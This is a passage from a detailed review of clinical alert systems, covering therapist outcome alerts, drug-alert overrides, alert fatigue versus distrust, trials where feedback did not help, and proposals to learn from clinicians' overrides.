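Therapists also worry that the forms burden patients. In the NHS study, discharged patients found the time the forms took acceptable, rating it 6.2 out of 7 on average. Their lowest rating, 4.7, was for whether the therapist used the answers in the session. Only 31% of those asked replied, and they may have been the patients who minded forms least.

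In the English trial, Delgadillo and colleagues found that alerts helped most when therapists had treated many patients, which is hard to explain if heavy workloads lead therapists to set alerts aside. For every ten extra patients a therapist treated, the alert group's advantage on the final PHQ-9 grew by about 0.7 points. Among therapists with fewer than 40 patients in the year, the two groups did about equally well.

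The researchers' explanation is sensible. A therapist with 80 patients can't discuss them all in supervision, and the alerts identified the ones to discuss. But caseload here means the number of each therapist's patients in the analysis, which is higher for those who give short treatments and lower for those who work part-time. It doesn't measure how rushed anyone felt. The trial also didn't record whether busy therapists looked at the alerts more often than others.

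### Did alerts narrow the gap between therapists?

Some therapists get better results than others with similar patients. In the English data, differences between therapists accounted for 9.6% of the variation in final depression scores. When Delgadillo and colleagues added the alerts, caseload and therapists' wish for other people's opinions to the model, that share fell to 6.6%, and the share for anxiety fell from 9.9% to 8.8%. They conclude that alerts narrowed the gap between more and less effective therapists, and cite a pooled analysis of American trials that found the same.

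The English calculation is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. Adding any therapist characteristic that predicts outcomes will reduce the unexplained differences between therapists, even if the alerts had no effect. A direct test would compare how much outcomes vary among therapists who had alerts with how much they vary among those who didn't.

Alerts may have narrowed some differences between therapists and widened others. In the model, control therapists who relied more on other people's opinions had patients who finished with worse depression, by about 1.2 points on the PHQ-9 for each standard deviation of reliance. With alerts, that difference nearly disappeared. The researchers suggest that the alerts and the set procedure gave these therapists the outside guidance they wanted. Therapists with larger caseloads did slightly worse than those with smaller ones without alerts,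 but did better with alerts, by a somewhat larger margin.

Both results came from an exploratory search through more than 20 characteristics, so either could be a chance finding. The caseload result is better supported because it held for depression, anxiety and daily functioning, while the other held only for depression.

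## Do clinicians stop responding when there are too many alerts?

In the English trial, alerts helped most when therapists had many patients, and those therapists presumably saw the most red signals. In general medicine, by contrast, doctors who see more alerts usually respond to a smaller share of them, a pattern called alert fatigue.

Clinicians may stop responding because they are overloaded, with too much to read and too little time to find what matters. They may also have learned to distrust the alerts because most past ones were false or repeated what they already knew. Removing alerts at random would relieve the overload but not the distrust, which depends on how often the alerts are right. Therapists probably get too few red signals to be overloaded, but the signals are wrong often enough to make therapists distrust them.

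### How often doctors override prescribing alerts

Researchers have counted overrides longest for drug alerts, which warn doctors about possible interactions, unsafe doses and allergic reactions when they order a drug. In 2003, when Heleen van der Sijs was a project leader for the electronic prescribing system at a university hospital in Rotterdam, doctors complained that it produced too many useless alerts and admitted that they often confirmed orders without reading the warnings.

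Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers on the problem. In the nine that gave figures, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, cite a more recent review with a range of 46% to 96%.

Some newer figures are near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports an override rate of 98.9% for 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023.

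A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. The Saudi doctors' two most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If those answers were true, doctors followed the advice in about 60% of the cases that the software counted as overrides. Some of them may have picked the quickest reason on the list. Many other overrides are justified, as the next section explains.

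A high override rate also doesn't show that clinicians are fatigued, because fatigue is a change over time and most of these figures don't track change. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, and that definition used only the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

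Ray and colleagues also suggest a rough test: if doctors override every type of alert at a similar rate, they have probably stopped reading them, but if the rates differ, the problem is more likely to be with particular alerts. In one hospital in van der Sijs's review, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose warnings and 53% of minor ones, but 85% of serious interaction warnings, so they were clearly telling alerts apart. Responses to the 2023 allergy alerts look more like fatigue, since clinicians overrode 98.5% of warnings about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others.

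But the rates could also be this similar because nearly all the alerts were useless. More than half of the allergy alerts were about opioids, and the reactions recorded most often in the overridden alerts were itching, rash and nausea. Itching and nausea are common side effects of opioids, and patients' records often list them as allergies.

One study in van der Sijs's review followed drug-allergy alerts for five years, during which the override rate rose from about 50% to about 75%. Across the studies, however, the review found no link between the number of alerts doctors got and the share they overrode. With so few studies, it could easily have missed a real link.

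### Testing overload against desensitisation

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared overload with another explanation, desensitisation. Desensitisation means responding less to something as it becomes familiar, as when people stop hearing a ticking clock. Unlike distrust, it would happen even if the alerts were always right.

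The study used records from the start of 2010 to mid-2013 on 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of primary care clinics in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders, but they accepted under 1% of the drug alerts, which was too few for the drug-alert data to show much.

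If overload made clinicians stop responding, they would accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. The researchers couldn't check a million alerts for relevance, so they measured uninformative alerts by counting repeats, which were alerts the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. If desensitisation were the cause, clinicians would accept a new reminder most often in its first months.

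The table shows the share of reminders that clinicians accepted, depending on whether they were above or below the median on each measure.

| Measure | Clinicians above the median | Clinicians below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Patients' number of illnesses | 18.9% | 23.5% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |

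Clinicians' workload made no difference to how often they accepted reminders. After adjustment for the other factors, each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each 5-point rise in the share of repeats with a 10% lower rate. Only six new reminders had run for long enough to test whether clinicians became desensitised. Acceptance of one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, fell after an early peak, but by late in the season many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere.

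Ancker and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports overload and not desensitisation. Their case against desensitisation is weak because it rests on only six reminders. The clinicians were also getting thousands of alerts a year, so they may already have been desensitised.

The evidence for overload is also mixed. The researchers counted repeated reminders as overload because dismissing them takes attention. But a clinician who ignores a reminder because earlier ones were useless is showing distrust, which explains the result on repeats at least as well. Only the result on reminders per visit clearly supports overload. However, clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, nearly twice as many for each extra drug alert. The researchers suspect a hidden cause, such as patients who take many drugs.

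Some of the link may also run in the other direction, because a dismissed reminder will probably reappear at the patient's next visit. Doctors who dismiss more reminders would then receive more of them, and more repeats. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats. That could be fatigue, but a doctor who has decided that a patient doesn't need a test has no reason to change their mind because the reminder reappears.

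Ancker and colleagues cite two smaller studies as evidence of overload. In one, a hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, and pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate would have fallen even if no pharmacist had changed their behaviour. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

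The other study is better evidence because it was randomised, so doctors' past decisions about their patients can't explain the result. It sent public health messages to clinicians by email, fax or text, and each extra message per week reduced their odds of remembering the content by 41%. However, remembering a message is not the same as acting on it.

### A depression alert among many others

The evidence closest to therapy alerts comes from clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles, which used an alert based on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. When a patient scored 5 or more, which suggests at least mild depression, a message appeared in the doctor's view of the record without interrupting their work. The doctor could use it to add a diagnosis, open guidance or record what they had done. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and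 colleagues (2022) analysed 55,649 visits to 418 doctors over about three and a half years, counting any click inside the alert as a response.

For each visit, the researchers counted how many alerts, excluding drug alerts, the doctor had seen in the previous 90 days. The busiest quarter had seen more than 720, an average of more than eight a day.

| Alerts seen in the past 90 days | Adjusted chance of responding to the depression alert |
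|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125–333 | 42.0% |
| 334–720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

Other alerts on screen during the same visit mattered much less than the alerts doctors had seen over the past three months. Doctors responded 35.2% of the time when the depression alert was the only one, and 29.7% when there were at least three others. If doctors were ignoring the alert because they had too much to read at that moment, the other alerts in the visit should have mattered more. The stronger effect of past alerts suggests that doctors had come to distrust the alerts or become desensitised to them. The researchers counted good and bad alerts together, so they couldn't tell which.

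The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for fixed differences between doctors, so it isn't explained just by doctors who dislike alerts also getting more of them. Timing is a bigger problem, because the adjustments did not include the date. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts per visit doubled, and the response rate to the depression alert, which had been steady at 50 to 60%, gradually declined afterwards. The decline began before a major software upgrade and before the pandemic, but anything else that changed over those months could have contributed, including the age of the alert itself.

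Doctors were still reading at least part of the alert, which displayed the patient's score. The odds of a response rose by about 5% with each point, so they were about 60% higher for a patient who scored 20 than for one who scored 10. Psychiatrists responded least, at 7.8%, compared with 35.2% for specialists in internal medicine. Psychiatrists probably already know that their patients are depressed, so their low response rate is poor evidence of neglect.

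### Over months, and over a shift

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, tested directly whether responses decline with repeated exposure. They tracked how 178 doctors responded over 36 weeks to an alert that helped recruit patients to a clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7% in each time period and was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Ancker and colleagues describe the fall as 2.7% a week from a starting rate of about 50%, but that would have left a response rate of about 19%, so the periods were probably longer than a week.

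Clinicians' response to alerts doesn't always decline. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. The warning appeared 2,361 times in five years, and prescribers accepted it 60% of the time in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. They accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 96% for patients who hadn't. They seem to have judged whether the warning contained anything new, much as the primary care clinicians did with repeated alerts.

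Tiredness may reduce response too. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of a decision-support tool built on several large language models in a busy emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Doctors' use of it fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each extra hour on shift reduced the odds of use by 28%. At that rate, doctors who used such a tool for half their patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

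Distrust is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. Yesil, who runs a health AI company, blames exhaustion, but departments may also get busier during a shift, and the fall over four weeks may be novelty wearing off. Doctors had to choose to open the tool, so the study shows how they treat optional help when they are tired. They might respond differently to an alert that appears on its own. Ancker and colleagues found that workload made no difference, but this doesn't contradict the study, because they measured visits per year, which can't show what happens at the end of a long day.

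Newton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 Australian hospital doctors for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors said their fatigue came and went with the type of shift, the time of day and their own mood. They also complained about timing. One opens a patient's chart with a specific goal and dismisses any alert that requires something else at that moment. A doctor who said the hospital's alerts were not effective added that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there", which suggests that doctors can distrust alerts completely without feeling fatigued by them.

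### What false alarms do

Experiments on alarms, many of them outside medicine, support distrust more directly, and Ancker and colleagues summarise the main findings. People respond less to alarms after a run of false ones (the cry-wolf effect). False alarms can also make people worse at the task that the alarm interrupts. People's response rates also tend to follow the share of alarms that are true (probability matching), so someone whose alarms are right a quarter of the time will tend to respond to about a quarter of them.

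Probability matching makes people miss true alarms when they can't tell them from false ones. In the control arm of the English trial, 68 of the 610 patients flagged by the red signal, or 11%, deteriorated. Suppose therapists had seen those signals and responded to 11% of them, or 68 patients, chosen at random. They would have responded to only about 8 of the patients who deteriorated and missed the other 60. In general, if a share p of alerts is true, a clinician who responds to that same share at random will miss a share 1 − p of the true ones.

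In this example, matching would have led therapists to the correct choice for about 80% of flagged patients, compared with 89% if they had ignored every signal. But counting correct choices treats a needless conversation and a missed deterioration as equally bad. Responding to every signal would take about nine conversations for each patient who was going to deteriorate, which is reasonable if the conversation is short and helps often enough.

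Automation researchers distinguish two kinds of trust. Compliance is acting when the alarm goes off, and reliance is carrying on with other work when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should mainly damage compliance, and missed events should mainly damage reliance. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore restore compliance but weaken reliance.

The distinction is useful for therapy alerts, where the absence of an alert is much more accurate than an alert. Only 1.8% of the unflagged patients in the English control arm reliably deteriorated. A therapist could reasonably doubt the red signals and still rely on their absence, so long as the patient had filled in the questionnaire. In a clinic where few patients fill it in, a signal is usually absent because there is no data.

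Hospital staff get far more false alarms than therapists do. *Alert Fatigue*, by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), cites a study in which the monitors on 66 intensive care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month. It gives the rate as 187 warnings per patient per day, but 2 million alerts would be nearly 1,000 per bed per day, so the lower figure probably counts only audible alarms. Wearable monitors can bring the same problem to ordinary wards. In the 2026 review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies. In some of these studies, staff ignored or switched off alarms that could have been signs of deterioration.

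### Which explanation could apply to therapists?

Researchers have hardly measured whether psychotherapists stop responding when they get too many alerts. The trials described so far mostly report therapists' overall use of feedback, and they don't show whether a therapist who has seen fifty red signals is less likely to act on the next one. Any answer has to come from other kinds of alert and from the available numbers.

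The alerts themselves were unlikely to overload therapists in the English trial. The software would have flagged 610 patients of the 38 control therapists, or about 16 patients per therapist over roughly a year. Even if each of those patients had a red signal at three sessions, each therapist would have seen about one signal a week. By comparison, primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system got more than 100 alerts a day, according to AHRQ.

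Therapists complain about lack of time, but most of that pressure comes from other work. They could still miss a red signal if a clinic puts it into a general medical record with dozens of other messages, as at the Los Angeles clinics. The decline over a shift in the emergency department suggests that a therapist might skip the graph for her last patient of the day.

Distrust is a more plausible explanation. A therapist who kept count of 16 patients with red signals would see about eight reliably improve and two reliably deteriorate, and might reasonably conclude that the signals mean little.

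What a clinician learns from the signals also depends on what she thinks they mean. Under probability matching, where she responds to signals as often as they prove correct, she would respond to about 11% if she reads them as predictions that the patient will end treatment worse off. With the same software and patients, she would respond to nearly half if she reads them as warnings that the patient may not improve enough.

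Therapists might learn to distrust alerts more slowly than people in experiments do. People in experiments usually find out quickly whether an alarm was true, while a therapist has to wait weeks. And if she responds to a signal and the patient recovers, she can't tell whether the signal was false or her response worked. The benefit was larger among the busiest English therapists, who had the most chances to learn distrust. This is some evidence that trained and supervised therapists who volunteer don't stop responding after a year of red signals.

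Therapists used to alerts in other software could also misread repeated signals. A repeated prescribing alert usually adds no new information. But in the German clinic where Ramsperger and colleagues compared alert rules, patients with three or more signals had considerably worse outcomes at the end of treatment than those with one. A therapist who dismisses a third red signal because she dismissed the first two would therefore be ignoring the most informative of the three.

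## When is it right to set an alert aside, and how can anyone tell?

Clinicians are right to set an alert aside when acting on it wouldn't help the patient, often because the alert is false. But in several trials, patients who really were doing badly gained nothing when their clinicians got the information, and in a few trials some of them did worse.

### Bad news without tools

The most detailed of these trials, reported in *Discouraging News May Be Worse Than No News* (Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano, 2018), randomly assigned 547 patients of 28 therapists at an outpatient mental health centre in Santiago, Chile, to five groups. The groups differed only in what the therapist found at the top of the patient's chart before each session. Patients filled in a questionnaire about their working relationship with the therapist and the OQ-30, a shorter version of the OQ-45 scored from 0 to 120.

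| What the therapist received | Patients | Average improvement (OQ-30 points) | Worse by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 | 10.4 | 5% |
| The patient's OQ-30 answers | 110 | 7.7 | 6% |
| The patient's answers about the relationship | 104 | 8.8 | 7% |
| Both sets of answers | 107 | 9.6 | 5% |
| Lambert's progress report, with warnings | 116 | 7.9 | 9% |

Therapists got no training in responding to the feedback and no clinical support tools, because the researchers wanted to test something a poorly funded service could afford. Each therapist had patients in several groups and could use the feedback or ignore it.

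Patients in all five groups improved at about the same rate, attended about equally often, and rated the relationship similarly. The results were the same for the 34% of patients who were not on track at some point, and when the researchers included only therapists who said they had used the feedback. In de Jong's Dutch trial, however, feedback helped off-track patients whose therapists reported using it.

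With about 110 patients in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 or larger, so it can't rule out the benefit of about 0.12 that other trials suggest for alerts alone.

The researchers then looked for kinds of patients who responded differently. Among patients who had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, those whose therapists received no feedback improved more than six times as fast as those whose therapists got the progress report. Off-track patients who had severe symptoms at the start also did best without feedback. The article reports this second analysis twice, with different figures. Both versions show harm to severely ill patients, but they differ on whether the progress report helped those with milder symptoms.

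Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano suggest that seeing bad scores every week discouraged therapists or made them insecure, and that therapists had no tools for responding to the scores. The researchers had expected severely ill patients to benefit most, and they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They didn't measure discouragement.

Their follow-up interviews give the explanation little support. A member of the team interviewed 27 of the 28 therapists, and 64.7% said they had used the feedback sometimes or always. That percentage doesn't match any whole number out of 27, so some therapists probably didn't answer. Most of those who used the feedback liked it. They found the OQ-30 useful for following depression and the other questionnaire for improving the relationship, and one said that filling in the forms made his patient feel "better cared for". Those who hadn't used it said they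 forgot or had no time, but would like feedback in future. The therapists may have been polite to the interviewer, though, who asked about feedback in general and not about particular patients.

Chance could plausibly explain these results. Only about 58 patients had been in a psychiatric hospital, or about a dozen per group. The researchers tested roughly seven characteristics against three outcomes, once for all patients and again for those off track. About two of these roughly 42 tests would be expected to come out significant by chance, and three did. Still, two of the three pointed to harm among severely ill patients, and other trials have found something similar.

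### Patients in crisis, and patients with personality disorders

van Oenen, Schipper and colleagues (2016), in *Feedback-informed treatment in emergency psychiatry*, studied 287 patients of an Amsterdam team that treats people who need help within 24 hours, for example because of a risk of suicide. Patients in the feedback group used PCOMS, the system of short scales that patient and therapist discuss in every session. If the scores showed no improvement early on, the therapist had to consult a colleague and consider other treatments, so these therapists had more support than those in Chile.

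After six weeks, patients with feedback had improved less than those in usual care. Their average score on a separate symptom questionnaire fell from 1.80 to 1.51, compared with a fall from 1.88 to 1.30 in usual care. In the feedback group, 69% of patients had not clearly improved, compared with 49% in usual care. By 12 weeks, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main endpoint, the groups' scores were about the same, at 1.22 and 1.26. However, only 129 patients still had scores by then, mostly because the others had finished treatment or skipped the forms.

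The PCOMS wellbeing scale showed no significant difference at six weeks. If the researchers had relied on it to measure outcomes, as many feedback trials do, they would have missed the setback.

They suggest that people in crisis are less able to reflect on their treatment, and that repeatedly seeing their own low scores may have demoralised them. Bad scores don't demoralise everyone, though. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* reports a randomised trial in which people who received their results after an online depression test were no more likely to get worse than people who didn't. But the participants were probably much less ill than the patients in Amsterdam.

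The Dutch researchers couldn't analyse off-track patients separately, because the usual-care group filled in the short scales only every six weeks. In *Adverse effects of outcome monitoring feedback in patients with personality disorders*, de Jong, Segaar and colleagues (2018) analysed off-track patients separately in day treatment and inpatient settings. During the first six months, feedback made these patients worse on the OQ-45 if they had a "cluster B" disorder, such as borderline personality disorder, or a personality disorder that fitted no specific type. Feedback did no harm to patients with the anxious "cluster C" disorders.

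All three trials randomised patients to feedback, and none randomised therapists to act on a warning or dismiss it. The trials are a reason for caution about sending bare warnings to the therapists of very ill patients, but they aren't evidence that a therapist who gets such a warning should ignore it.

### A kidney alert that was nearly always right

The clearest case of accurate alerts that didn't help comes from *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which tested a pop-up warning in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function with no symptoms of its own. A routine blood test shows it, but doctors often miss it. The software randomly assigned 6,030 patients either to an alert that appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened their record, or to a silent alert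 that was logged but never displayed.

The alerts were almost all correct. Laboratory errors wrongly identified only 11 of the 6,030 patients as having the condition. Doctors recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with alerts and 63% of the others, and ordered slightly more tests for those with alerts. Yet 21.3% of patients with alerts died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of the others. One likely reason is that doctors have no proven treatment for the condition, so knowing about it earlier may not help.

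At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 without (8.6%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.003). The 8.6% matches the death rate for the same condition at those hospitals in the previous two years, so the comparison group's death rate doesn't seem to have been unusually low.

But the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status after seeing the results, and six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways. The test for differences in deaths across all six hospitals gave a much weaker result (p = 0.05). In the four teaching hospitals, fewer patients died with alerts (213) than without (232), and deaths in the whole trial were almost equal (272 with alerts and 265 without). Anyone who accepts that alerts killed patients in the small hospitals should also consider that they may have saved some in the teaching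 hospitals.

Wilson and colleagues looked for a mechanism, but none of the candidates they examined (extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts) explained the deaths. They call their finding on deaths hypothesis generating, but their statement that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect" goes further than their evidence.

Other studies of kidney alerts also show little effect on survival. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths. Results seem to depend heavily on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that patients did better with alerts in seven of ten non-randomised studies, while three randomised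 trials found less benefit and possible harm in some groups.

Alerts might do more good if the software predicted which patients an alert would help, instead of which patients are ill. The review *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes an attempt to do this with data from an earlier randomised trial of 2,393 patients, which had found no overall benefit from alerts. The analysis suggested that alerts might help older patients, women and people whose kidneys had been working well. This kind of model needs data from patients who were randomly assigned to have no alert, and few hospitals collect it.

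### What each mistake costs

An alert can be true or false, and the clinician can act on it or set it aside.

| | Clinician acts | Clinician sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| **True alert** | The patient gains if an effective response exists. If not, the effort is wasted and may do harm. | The patient loses whatever the response would have achieved. |
| **False alert** | The clinician loses time, and may change a treatment that was working. | Nothing is lost. |

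Suppose that p is the chance that an alert is true, B is the average benefit of acting on a true one, and C is the average cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

In the control arm of the English trial, 11% of the flagged patients deteriorated. At that rate, acting on an alert is worthwhile only if the average benefit to a patient who would otherwise deteriorate is at least about eight times the harm of a needless response. The alert system in that trial seems to have prevented only about four in ten deteriorations among flagged patients, so a deterioration would have to be about 20 times as bad as a needless response for acting to be worthwhile.

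A ten-minute conversation about the score easily passes that test, since a patient who deteriorates may lose months. Abandoning a therapy halfway through may not pass it. For the kidney alert, B was close to zero on average, so even a perfectly accurate alert would not have been worthwhile.

The calculation uses an average p, but the clinician may know something about this patient that makes p higher or lower. Whether she is right to set the alert aside then depends on how good that knowledge is.

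### Judging a dismissed alert

Reviewers usually judge whether doctors were right to dismiss a drug alert by reading the patient's record afterwards and comparing the decision with written criteria for that type of alert. For an allergy alert, for instance, they check whether the patient has taken the drug safely before.

Ray and colleagues found that researchers seldom publish the results, so there is no reliable overall figure for the share of overrides that were appropriate. The share is probably high for some alerts, such as the Saudi drug-interaction warnings and the opioid allergy warnings, but it could be very different for alerts about doses in patients with failing kidneys.

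Reviewers can judge only what the clinician wrote down. Most of the therapists' notes that Hatfield and colleagues read did not mention the client's progress, so a reviewer could not have told a considered decision from an oversight.

Asking clinicians for a reason when they override an alert helps, provided the options are useful. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types by cause. They were writing about treatment recommendations, but the types also fit the therapist in the invented clinic.

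| Type of override | What it could mean for the therapist | Is she right to set the alert aside? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows he filled in the form the day after a funeral. | Probably, for this week |
| Judgment | She thinks he feels worse because he has started talking about his father. | Perhaps |
| Workflow | She has four minutes and plans to raise it next week. | Only if she does |
| Protocol | Her clinic requires a supervisor to approve any change of plan. | Only if she tells the supervisor |
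| Capability | She believes the score but doesn't know what to do. | No, she needs help |

Decisions to set an alert aside on clinical judgment are the hardest to assess. Patients in exposure or trauma therapy do sometimes get worse before they get better, but the therapists in Hannan and colleagues' study were also confident about clients who went on to deteriorate. A therapist can test her explanation by writing down when she expects the score to fall. If she expects it to fall by session eight and it hasn't, her explanation was probably wrong, and there is still time to change the plan.

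### Following a wrong alert

*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) contrasts alert fatigue with automation bias, in which clinicians trust the software too much and let its output replace their own checking.

Automation bias can make a clinician act on a false alert or overlook a problem because no alert appeared. The second mistake is easy to make in therapy because having no red signal is usually reassuring. In the English control arm, eight of the 447 unflagged patients deteriorated. Therapists who asked how patients were doing only when the graph turned red could have missed all eight.

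Alerts can also prompt treatment that they don't recommend. In the kidney trial, the researchers left intravenous fluids off the alert's linked list of suggested orders because fluids carry some risk. Doctors still ordered a fluid drip for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of the others. Wilson and colleagues wonder whether alerts push doctors to act when no action is needed, perhaps from fear of being sued. The extra fluids did not explain the deaths, so this finding doesn't prove that over-reliance on alerts caused harm.

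A high acceptance rate is not necessarily good practice. Singh and colleagues describe an invented clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking, so the clinician's agreement carries almost no information. To detect this, a clinic has to compare how often someone acts on true alerts with how often they act on false ones. Suppose one therapist acts on 95% of both kinds, and another acts on 90% of true alerts and 40% of false ones. If each saw the 610 flags in the English control arm, the first would act on about 580 and the second on about 280, but the second would miss only three or four more of the 68 patients who deteriorated.

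### Why hindsight misleads

Comparing true and false alerts requires knowing which were which, but the records stop showing this once clinicians start responding. If a therapist acts on a red signal and the patient recovers, the signal looks like a false alarm.

The English trial shows how large the distortion can be, because the same software flagged patients in both groups but only one group of therapists saw the flags.

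| | Therapists never saw the flags | Therapists saw the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 610 | 678 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorated | 68 | 44 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 11.1% | 6.5% |
| Share of all deteriorations that were flagged | 89% | 90% |

At least part of the gap between the two columns is probably the benefit of the alerts. An auditor with only the second column would count that benefit as error. They would conclude that 93 or 94 of every 100 flags were false, and might recommend switching the system off.

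A model retrained on these records would learn that patients like these are fairly safe. It would flag fewer of them, therapists would stop responding, and some of the patients would deteriorate again. If therapists had prevented every deterioration, the model would learn that a rising score is harmless.

Hatherley and Sparrow cite a well-known case of a similar error, in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned to classify patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did die less often in the records, because doctors knew they were in danger and treated them intensively. The developers spotted the problem before anyone used the model on patients. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that a model that keeps learning after launch could pick up such an error while in use.

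Hindsight is just as unreliable for a single patient. If a therapist ignores a red signal and the patient doesn't deteriorate, that doesn't show she was right, because about nine in ten flagged patients in the control arm didn't deteriorate either. Nor does deterioration show that she was negligent, since the trial suggests that about six in ten of the patients who deteriorate would have done so even if she had seen and acted on the signal. A fair reviewer would judge the decision on what she knew at the time, ideally without knowing how the patient fared.

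The best remedy for the system as a whole is to hide a small, random share of alerts, as the kidney trial did with its silent alerts. Outcomes in those patients show how often the alerts are correct when nobody responds, and comparing them with outcomes in the other patients shows whether responding helps. Withholding alerts is easier to defend when nobody knows whether they help, as is currently true of many.

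### Using overrides to train the software

Singh and colleagues, who work at Altitude, a company whose clinical AI system is already in use, propose that software should learn from clinicians who disagree with it. When a doctor rejects a recommendation and does something else, the software would record that she preferred her choice to the recommended one for that patient. Developers train chatbots on similar comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers. Here the person choosing is an expert, and the patient's later health provides a check on her choice.

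The obvious danger is that doctors also reject good advice. In their example, software recommends a heart failure drug that guidelines support, and 35 of 50 doctors refuse because they have never prescribed it. A system that simply counted votes would learn to stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, and their remedy is to give more weight to doctors who are skilled in that area:

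weight = β₀ + β₁ × skill

Skill runs from 0 to 1. The constant β₀ is the weight that everyone gets, and β₁ sets how much skill adds.

Whether this works depends on the constants β₀ and β₁. Suppose the 35 doctors who refuse have a skill of 0.2, the 15 who accept have 0.9, and the system takes a simple weighted vote. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the refusals total 9.8 and the acceptances 13.7, so the system keeps the good advice. With both constants at 0.5, the totals are 21 and 14.3, so the system suppresses the advice.

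The estimate of skill is a bigger problem. The system rates a doctor as skilled in an area if its own model predicts her decisions well, so doctors who agree with the model tend to count as experts. A doctor would lose influence by being right when the model is wrong, and could gain it by accepting everything. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. But, as with hindsight, those outcomes depend on what clinicians did. They accept that the check needs statistical methods for separating cause from coincidence, which they leave to others.

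They also point out that the system can't correct some of its own mistakes. Once it stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or reject it. Override rates then fall, so the system appears to improve while patients who needed the recommendation go without it. They suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the model now rates poorly, which resembles the random silent alerts in reverse.

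They have not yet published results, and the proposal fits therapy alerts poorly. The system would estimate a clinician's skill in each area from an expected 10,000 to 15,000 decisions over six months, but a therapist in the English trial would have had about 16 flagged patients in a year. The list of reasons for overriding is more useful to a small clinic, which could review a few dozen dismissed alerts by hand to find out whether therapists lacked time, lacked ideas or knew something the questionnaire had missed.

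### Does anyone check after launch?

Few hospitals seem to record how clinicians respond to alerts, though they need this record to know whether dismissed alerts were rightly dismissed. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the software after launch. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because 12 studies is a small sample and a hospital may monitor its software without mentioning it in a paper. Even clinicians who oversee the software may not record how their colleagues respond to it.

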